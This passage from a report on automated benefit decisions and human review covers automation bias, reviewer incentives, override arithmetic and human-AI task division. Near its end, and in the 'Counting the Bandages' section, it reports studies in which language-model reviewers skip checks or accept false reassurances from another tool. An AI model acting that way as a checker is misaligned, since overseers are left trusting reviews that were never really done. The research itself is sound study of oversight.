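Legal authority comes first, since a more accurate program doesn't help if the agency has no right to use it. The lawyers should see the actual formula and an example. It is much harder to give a vague answer to "May we assume that this woman earned A$1,000 in a fortnight when she earned nothing?" than to a question about "income matching". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that proposals go to ministers with legal advice on whether they need a change in the law, so that nobody can quietly leave the advice out. Australia has not yet settled its general rules for automated decisions. The Attorney-General is preparing a framework, and an independent member of parliament introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require agencies to assess risks and explain decisions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency)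 Bill 2026* (2026).

Next, the agency should run the system on real cases without acting on the results, while employees work out the correct answers for a random sample. A small sample is enough to reveal a very bad system. If 93 percent of accusations are false, a sample of 30 will contain about 28 false ones, so Michigan could have discovered the problem in a week or two.

An agency has to trial the version it will launch. HMRC removed the payroll check after its pilot, and Australia's care department cited trials of earlier versions of its tool. Even a change that looks like mere streamlining is a reason to repeat the trial, as is a change in the law.

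The last check is whether people will hear about a decision, and have time to answer, before their money stops. Failing to reply shouldn't count as an admission, because the notice may have gone to an old address or an account nobody reads. In 2009 Indiana's automated system cut off benefits to Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she had missed a renewal appointment while in hospital, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

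Waiting often costs very little money. Suppose HMRC had written to all 23,794 parents and kept paying them for another month. The 17,048 who were entitled would have lost nothing. If none of the others had qualified and each had one child, the extra month would have cost about £760,000 at the 2025 rate of £26.05 a week, and HMRC could have tried to recover it.

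## Why experts stop checking

Michigan's unemployment agency made many wrong fraud findings even when an employee took part. Many agencies rely on human review to catch a system's mistakes, but experiments on doctors and teachers suggest that it can fail even when the reviewers know their field well and know that software can be wrong.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. Half of them, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

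*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases may have been nearer 28 points. No group worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap reflects help from the good advice rather than harm from the bad. The study also had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the AI training may have helped, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

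### Attention moves to other tasks

Psychologists call it complacency when people monitor a system too little to notice its failures. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

A disability examiner might have a recommendation to check, a claimant on the phone and a report due at five. The claimant will complain if she hangs up, and her manager will ask for the report, but nothing happens if she approves the recommendation after a glance. If the system is right 99 times in 100, a glance gives her the same result as a thorough check 99 times in 100. She won't notice the one error, because she would have needed a thorough check to see it, so she keeps concluding from experience that a glance is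 enough.

### Rare errors look like false alarms

A reviewer who looks closely still has to recognise the error, which is hard when errors are rare, as they are in fraud detection. Suppose the code makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A sign of trouble, such as a date that doesn't fit, appears in 80 of the wrong decisions and in 5 percent of the correct ones. The reviewer will see the sign 575 times, and 495 of those decisions will be correct. After following up about six false alarms for every real error, she may start to ignore the sign.

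People also miss rare things while looking straight at them. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched pictures for a particular kind of object. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

A reviewer who saves effort by checking only the cases she finds difficult will miss errors if the software fails on easy ones, as language models often do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems excelled at some hard tasks but failed at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

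### The output becomes the starting point

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, even if the number is wrong. Psychologists call this anchoring, and researchers often measure it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist thinks that 30 percent of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, the software estimates 50 percent, and she settles on 40. She has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the software's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

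Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make this kind of estimate for 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall, but it also influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' own first estimates did. The researchers put the rate of wrong advice overturning a correct first estimate at about 7 percent, within the range of 6 to 11 percent found in earlier medical studies.

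Time pressure made these reversals worse but not more frequent. Experts relied more on the AI when they had to hurry, and when it misled them, their estimates were further from the truth.

Some of the reversals may have had little to do with the AI. An expert who sees the same image twice, two weeks apart, will often give different answers. A control group that made both estimates without help would have shown how many correct answers people abandon on their own.

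### Outcomes that seem to confirm the label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice a bad system once they see what happens to their patients. It reports two experiments with 223 physicians, each of whom saw 60 invented patients with a rare disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were false, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups.

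In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients labeled "high" and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20), but the ratings averaged 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

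The physicians' own choices made the label look right. At those treatment rates, about 65 percent of the "high" patients would recover and about 48 percent of the "low" ones, because fewer "low" patients got the drug. To detect this, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group. A typical physician had about 27 in one group and 17 in the other, too few to rule out a real difference of 25 points, so keeping some faith in the label was not obviously unreasonable.

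The 118 physicians in the second experiment made an error that is harder to excuse. This time the drug did nothing. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0, but the physicians gave averages of 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group. Sixty patients would normally be enough to show that a drug was not that effective.

Neither experiment included labels from a human colleague, so they can't show that physicians trust an AI's label more than anyone else's. The task was also artificial, since real patients come with a medical history and test results. But in the first experiment, the physicians' general attitudes to AI, and how reliable they thought this one was, made no detectable difference to how closely they followed it, which is worrying for anyone who relies on sceptical staff.

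### Skills fade without practice

Reviewing a system's work requires the skill to do that work, and automation takes away the practice. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem, mainly in industrial control rooms. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to take over when something unusual happens. Unusual situations are the hard ones, so she needs more skill than before, but she has had less chance to develop it.

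The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, and used it in some examinations but not in others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers only the examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

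Nobody assigned patients to the AI at random, so the patients examined without it in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in that period, and doctors find fewer adenomas when they hurry. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and that habit would be easier to reverse. Even so, an agency whose examiners have approved a model's recommendations for five years should not assume that they could decide the claims themselves if the model failed.

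### Who pays for a missed error

Even a skilled and attentive reviewer may have little reason to check. Suppose code gets 99 percent of its decisions right, and each wrong one costs the organisation $10,000. A reviewer can check a decision in $15 worth of time and catches half the errors. The average value of a check is

chance of an error × chance of catching it × cost of the error
= 0.01 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $50.

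The organisation therefore gains $35 from each check after paying for it. But suppose the reviewer personally bears only $500 of the cost of an error, perhaps through a worse appraisal. A check is then worth only $2.50 to her (0.01 × 0.5 × $500). If she has to stay late to finish her quota of files, the $15 of time is her own, and it is rational for her to skip the check.

| | Organisation | Reviewer |
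|---|---|---|
| Cost of one missed error | $10,000 | $500 |
| Value of one check | $50 | $2.50 |
| Cost of one check | $15 | $15 |
| Error rate above which checking pays | 0.3% | 6% |

When the error rate is between 0.3 and 6 percent, the organisation wants the reviewer to check, but she has no reason to. At the current error rate, checking would be worthwhile for her only if she bore at least $3,000 of the cost of each error. The quota matters as much as the penalty. If she had time to spare and a check took only $1 worth of effort, she would check even for a gain of $2.50.

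A benefits agency can be in the reviewer's position itself, since the claimant bears the cost of a wrongful refusal.

Blame can also make a reviewer accept output she suspects is wrong. If she accepts a wrong output, she can say she followed the system, but if she overrides it and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone. Suppose a wrong acceptance costs her $500 and a wrong override costs her $2,000. By the threshold formula for acting on a score, she should override only if the chance that the system is wrong exceeds 2,000/2,500, or 80 percent. But if the two mistakes harm the claimant equally, the right threshold is 50 percent.

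The evidence for unequal blame is indirect. *Computer Says No* (2021) describes how people hold automated systems responsible for outcomes, and says that those who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites a finding that accountability reduces automation bias. Albright's bail study fits too, since judges became more lenient when they could put part of the blame on a recommendation. None of these sources measures how much worse a wrong override is for an employee than a wrong acceptance, and the answer probably differs between workplaces.

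A reviewer may also skip checks because she thinks the system is better than it is. If she believed the code above was wrong only once in 1,000 decisions, she would value a check at $5 to the organisation and conclude that it wasn't worth $15, even if she cared only about the organisation's interests.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this kind of mistake with reviewers, apparently language models rather than people, who checked drafts of client briefs for wrong figures. When the instructions put the drafter's error rate at 3 percent instead of the true 30 percent, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewers looked something up every time, and no wrong figures reached the client. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the instructions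 counted each missed error as a loss of 600 minutes, which averages to 135 minutes per draft.

The reviewers were able to find the errors. Across the whole test, they corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line exposing it, and all 16 errors that got through came from reviews where they never looked at such a line. *Counting the Bandages* uses the rule of thumb for failure-free tests to estimate how much evidence anyone who wants to drop review would need. The organisation in the table would need about 1,000 error-free audits to show that the error rate is below 0.3 percent.

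### Which experts defer, and to what

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts the same student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told them that either a person or an AI had awarded it. The experts could then correct the score. They were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

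When the score was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22 percent further from the right mark if they thought the score came from an AI rather than a human. A typical error of 10 points under the human label, for example, would become about 12 points under the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The teachers seem to have taken strictness as a sign of competence. This is a problem for an agency that runs a benefits system, because harsh errors are wrongful refusals, the ones its staff most need to catch.

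Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. The pathologists relied less on the AI when they were more experienced or more confident in their own unaided estimates. Experience also helped in an earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), but not nearly enough. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 percent of the time when the supposed AI suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. The people compared in these studies differ in many ways, but together the results suggest that an agency should pick reviewers for their experience of the cases rather than their enthusiasm for software.

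Some experts give software too little weight. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to diagnose and treat invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians gave an initial judgment, which they could revise after seeing either an AI's prediction or the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. The prediction and the test were equally accurate, but the physicians changed their beliefs 41 percent less in response to the AI. About a third of them largely ignored it.

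The physicians who did use the AI made different mistakes. They ignored that its positive and negative results were not equally informative. When they saw the AI's prediction alongside a signal that added nothing new, they counted the same information twice. These mistakes led them to prescribe more antibiotics in this experiment. Physicians can evidently distrust a tool on average and still misread it when they use it.

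People may also accept advice selectively, when it agrees with what they already believe. In two experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. But in the second experiment, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

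A fair model can produce unfair results if reviewers accept its output more readily for one group than for another. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups. If reviewers correct 50 errors in the first group but only 30 in the second, 50 people in the first group and 70 in the second remain wrongly flagged. An audit of the model alone would miss this disparity.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a real workplace. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Unlike the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, they could compare the score with other information about each case.

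### When following the system is reasonable

Some of this behaviour is reasonable, although the word "bias" implies a mistake in reasoning. Suppose an examiner working alone is right 90 percent of the time, the code is right 99 percent of the time, and she can't tell which of its decisions are wrong. Her best policy is to accept all of them. She will then make a commission error in one case out of 100, but she would make more errors if she trusted her own judgment instead.

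The same is true of anchoring. If an expert and a system are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best estimate is halfway between theirs, a weight of advice of 0.5. If the system's typical error is half the size of the expert's, the best weight is 0.8. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move only about 30 percent of the way towards advice. The pathologists gave the AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own. Judged against the best weights, they were using it sensibly, and the resulting mistakes came from a practice that made them more accurate overall.

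Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that complacency is often the wrong explanation for such errors, though it seems the natural one. How a person uses a computer's help depends on the particular case, her skills and the program's design, and these affect one another. "Automation bias" is therefore a poor diagnosis if a manager takes it to mean that the staff are careless and need to be reprimanded.

The word is fair when the reviewer had evidence against the output and didn't use it, or when getting that evidence would have been worth the effort. The payslips in the file showing that the claimant's earnings were back pay are such evidence, and the physicians who thought a useless drug worked had it too. The hypothetical examiner who can't tell good decisions from bad ones has no such evidence.

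An organisation can test whether its reviewers are useful by comparing how often they accept right and wrong output. If they accept 95 percent of both, they aren't telling the two apart. Reviewers who accept 95 percent of the right decisions and only 40 percent of the wrong ones are more discerning, but they can still make the results worse. If the code makes 10,000 decisions and 100 are wrong, they will reject 60 wrong ones and 495 right ones. If each rejection reverses the decision, the number of errors rises from 100 to 535. A reviewer's suspicion is therefore a good reason to investigate a decision, but often not enough to justify overriding it.

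### Engineers and AI-written code

Software engineers know better than most people how code fails, and in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, more distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46 percent) than trusted it (33 percent). How they use AI-written code is a better test of that distrust than their survey answers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting it. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90 percent of these changes to AI.

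The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Throughout the period, people approved about half of all changes without comment. Meanwhile, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The engineers were doing more reviewing than before, which suggests they had not stopped caring. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. By those figures, the company's engineers were commenting on roughly two-thirds more changes in total. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Because there were so many more changes, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

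Engineers were also no more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. Once the goal was in place, AI-written changes received about 9 percent more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to completion. They were no less likely to get a human review. This is what one would expect if engineers distrusted the code but had too little time to act on their distrust.

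The loss of human review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. They could also miss the same kinds of errors as the AI that wrote the code, and the reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* show that software, too, can rely too heavily on a source. The company could check for missed defects by having engineers carefully review a random sample of the unread changes while it still has enough people with the skills to do so. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that long reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to check its code.

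## Design a human check that catches errors

Organisations add human review to catch a system's errors, but reviewers also overturn correct decisions. An agency needs only a few measurements to find out whether its reviewers improve or worsen the results.

### When a reviewer helps

Let e be the share of the code's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer detects and corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. The errors left after her review are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

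final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the code gets 4 percent of benefit claims wrong, and a reviewer catches 40 percent of the errors but overturns 2 percent of the correct decisions. Of 10,000 claims, 400 start out wrong. The reviewer corrects 160 of them, which leaves 240, but wrongly overturns 192 of the 9,600 correct decisions. That makes 432 errors, or 4.32 percent, so the agency is paying for a review that makes its decisions worse. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of the errors and overturns only 0.5 percent of the correct decisions leaves 120 errors and adds 48, which lowers the error rate to 1.68 percent.

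Review reduces errors when the final rate is below e. Subtracting e(1 − d) from both sides of that inequality gives

e·d > (1 − e)·f

The left side is the share of all decisions that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share she makes wrong. So more than half of her overrides have to be correct. An agency can check this from a sample of overrides, even if it doesn't know e, d or f.

The condition gets harder to meet as the code improves. When 20 percent of decisions are wrong, the reviewer has to be more than 4 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. At 4 percent she has to be more than 24 times as likely, so the first reviewer above, who was only 20 times as likely, would fall short. At 1 percent she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

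This arithmetic treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose the reviewer sees only refusals, 4 percent of them are wrong, and a wrongful refusal does as much harm as five wrongful awards. The left side is then multiplied by five, and even the first reviewer does about four times as much good as harm. It also helps to let her ask for a payslip or a second opinion when she has doubts. She will overturn fewer correct decisions if she can find out more first.

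### What overrides do in practice

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues comes close to testing this condition in a real workplace. In it, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The researchers looked at how many of the people each judge released missed court or were arrested again, and compared this with an estimate for the same number of releases chosen by the algorithm. A judge who overrides only because she is more lenient than the algorithm's designers therefore doesn't count as inaccurate.

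On average, the overrides raised this misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than random overrides would have. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges rejected 12 percent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, so they were not overriding only in rare, obvious cases.

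The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar experience and political leanings to their colleagues but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The important difference seems to be how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

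A few reviewers can improve decisions a lot, but a manager can't identify them by seniority or by counting their overrides. She needs many cases with known outcomes for each reviewer. Angelova and colleagues suggest that training the other reviewers to look at the useful facts might work, but they did not test this.

Public pressure doesn't seem to be a substitute for a well-designed human check. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct barely changed, and the judges soon went back to deciding as they had before.

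Restaurant inspectors have wasted good predictions in a similar way. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022, preliminary draft) studied a city department whose inspectors normally chose which restaurants to visit. For eight weeks, the department gave inspectors lists that mixed their own top choices with those of two algorithms. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, while the other used machine learning and added data from Yelp.

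The restaurants the algorithms chose had over 50 percent more violations than those the inspectors chose, and the simple average did nearly as well as the complicated model. But the inspectors were only half as likely to visit a restaurant chosen by an algorithm as one they had ranked highly themselves. Dislike of algorithms probably wasn't the reason, because the department had not told them where the extra names came from. The researchers looked for other benefits, such as less travel or more overdue inspections completed, and found little sign of any.

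The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), is slightly more favorable to the inspectors. It says that they departed from the lists partly to serve the department's other aims, though those aims did not end up better served. It also says that the better predictions did not "fully" lead to better decisions, which implies that decisions improved somewhat.

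### People and AI together

Judges and inspectors might be unusual, so it helps to look at a larger set of experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 that each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in standard deviations so that tasks scored in different ways could be combined. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

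The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. The review condition would predict this, because people who are less accurate than a system will usually struggle to tell its mistakes from its correct answers.

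Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, a random result from the combination would beat a random result from the better one alone about 40 percent of the time.

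The second analysis is less solid than its size suggests. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Using the better of two measured scores as the standard is also slightly unfair, because the higher score may be partly luck. Still, the two analyses agree, and they share few studies. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is only a correlation.

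Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments understate how well people could do. They re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis and found that the typical one lasted a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave people the correct answers during the task. In those, the person and the AI together beat the better of the two working alone by 0.12 on average, while in the rest they fell short by 0.17. Neither figure differs clearly from zero, and no study varied the feedback itself, so the difference may arise because tasks that allow feedback suit people better.

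### Review in name only

If a reviewer approves everything, d and f are both zero and the error rate is the same as it would be without review, even though the organisation can still say that a person made every decision.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used a system called PxDx to reject more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022. The doctors signed the rejections in batches, so they spent an average of only 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool that matched diagnosis and treatment codes, sped up payment to doctors, and denied nobody care because it ran after treatment.

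Cigna's reply is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, since a fixed rule about matching codes may need little medical judgment, but it does little to justify the doctors' signatures, which added nothing if nobody opened the files. A patient whose claim is denied after treatment may have to pay the bill.

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that laws often encourage this. He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and found that they relied on abilities people mostly don't have, such as spotting a bad recommendation. He thinks such policies do harm because they make a flawed system look safe enough to use. Green proposes that an agency show evidence that its algorithm is suitable and its oversight works before it adopts either, and then let the public examine that evidence.

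The minority of good judges suggests that Green is too pessimistic about what people can do. But his remedy makes sense even if he is, because an agency that expects its reviewers to catch errors should be able to say how many they catch.

Nominal review can also leave the reviewer blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and those who built it. A caseworker who has four minutes per file and whose name goes on every decision is in this position. If managers want to hold her responsible for errors, they have to give her the time, information and authority to correct them.

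### Getting people to check

One remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people were less likely to accept wrong AI advice when the design included steps like this than when it only showed them an explanation. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The risk is that people cling to their first answer. In the urinary infection experiment, the Danish physicians gave their own judgment first, and about a third of them then largely ignored a useful prediction.

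The greater drawback is that a reviewer who decides every case from scratch saves the organisation no work. It therefore makes sense to reserve this method for a random sample and for decisions that could do serious harm.

Explanations are cheaper and more popular, but they often fail to help. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and other research in which they reduced overreliance because checking the answer was much easier than working it out. An examiner can easily check an explanation that cites a payslip, but not one like "employment history contributed 31 percent".

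Explanations may also need to be paired with feedback. In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, people who got explanations but never learned the right answers scored 0.31 below whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. People who got both explanations and feedback scored 0.3 above it, though this result rests on 24 comparisons and could be due to chance. Giving reviewers feedback costs little in lending, but a benefits agency would have to pay a second team to recheck its refusals.

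Planting errors is another way to provide feedback. Airports do this by adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling the screener straight afterwards whether she found them. An agency could put files with known mistakes into an examiner's queue. People tend to miss rare things, so making errors more common should help examiners catch them. Planting errors also measures d directly.

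Someone has to prepare realistic files and make sure a planted decision never reaches a claimant. The files can only contain mistakes that somebody thought of, so examiners may do well on them and still miss new kinds. Examiners who expect traps may also become too suspicious and overturn more correct decisions. The agency should therefore include files with correct decisions and count how many of those the examiners overturn, which also gives it f.

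### Choosing which cases people decide

All these methods are meant to make a person better at checking everything. The alternative is to give people only the cases where they are likely to do better than the code. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) works out how to choose those cases and tests the method on fact-checking.

Their participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, working without internet access, and the researchers had calibrated its estimates.

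Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that the answer is yes, and let V(x) be how often people are right when they see that estimate. Someone who simply follows the AI is right with probability x if x is above one half, and 1 − x if it is below. The rule is to let the AI decide the cases where following it would be right more often than V(x), and to leave the rest to people.

About 1,500 participants judged 30 statements each, which was enough to estimate V(x). When the AI's estimate was 50 percent, following it would have been no better than a coin toss, while people were right 62 percent of the time. When the estimate was 81 percent, people were right about 79 percent of the time, slightly less often than if they had agreed with the AI. People were more accurate than the AI when its estimate was between 33 and 69 percent, so people should decide those statements.

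The researchers then tried five designs on about 2,000 new participants. The table adds the AI working alone for comparison.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
| People, seeing only a low, middling or high estimate | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise, without its estimate | 74.7% |
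| The AI when confident, people otherwise, seeing its estimate | 74.9% |

The common arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's output and decides every case, did worse than the AI alone. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest did best. Showing people the AI's estimates for their cases made no detectable difference. An agency could therefore let people decide the uncertain cases without seeing the estimates, which would also remove the risk of automation bias in those cases.

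The participants trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. They also spent about 40 percent less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as completely uncertain, though this did little harm to their accuracy. They learned the right answer after every statement and still underused the AI, so there is reason to doubt that feedback alone will fix the problem Berger and colleagues describe.

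Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026 that could search the web. The model alone was right on 86.4 percent of statements. If people saw its estimate and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. Under the best division of statements between people and the AI, people would decide 13.9 percent, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, and accuracy would be only 0.4 percentage points higher than with the AI alone. People would prevent about one error for every 35 statements they decided, compared with one in 20 with GPT-4o. These figures assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

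A benefits agency can copy the procedure but should set its own cut-offs. The figures of 33 and 69 percent come from online participants judging neutral facts, and professionals may behave differently. In earlier work by Agarwal and others, radiologists judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. The agency would show examiners the calibrated score on a sample of claims with known answers, work out how often the examiners are right at each level of the score, and compare that with the score. If wrongful refusals do more harm, it should weight them more heavily before deciding who gets which cases.

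The method's one serious weakness is that a model can be confidently wrong. A program that mishandles back pay may give every claim that involves it a high score for refusal, so none of them would reach a person. The agency also needs to send people a random sample of the confident cases and look for groups of claimants for whom the code keeps failing.

### Reading mammograms in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested a way of dividing work between radiologists and AI in routine breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two procedures. In the usual one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, two read those that scored 10, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

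Radiologists in the AI group made 44 percent fewer readings and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. False positives were about equal, at 1.5 and 1.4 percent. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a more important result. The researchers reported in 2026 that there were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the AI group did no worse.

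MASAI is better evidence than most experiments on human review because it involved real patients and followed them for two years. The AI never cleared a woman by itself, so the trial provides little evidence about removing people altogether. It also can't separate the benefit of the marks on the images from the benefit of moving the second reader to the riskiest cases. The hospitals used one AI product and fairly experienced radiologists, so results might be worse with another product or less experienced radiologists.

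### Letting an AI do the checking

An AI checker doesn't get tired or have a quota to finish, but it can defer to another system just as people do. Liu and Gao tested this with language models that looked for security flaws in code and received notes from a separate code-analysis program. Some notes were true. Others were falsely reassuring, such as a note that the code checks a number before using it when it doesn't, or falsely alarming, with a note that such a check was missing when it was there. The models could have caught every false note by reading the code.

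False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. False assurances did more harm. One model found 75 percent of the real flaws with true notes and 64 percent with false assurances. Among seven models tested later, the worst drop was 19 percentage points. Some models were hardly affected, partly because they called nearly everything unsafe regardless of the notes.

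Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. The instruction that worked best in one set of tests failed in the next. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then show it which notes had failed the check. This recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model. The gain for another was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

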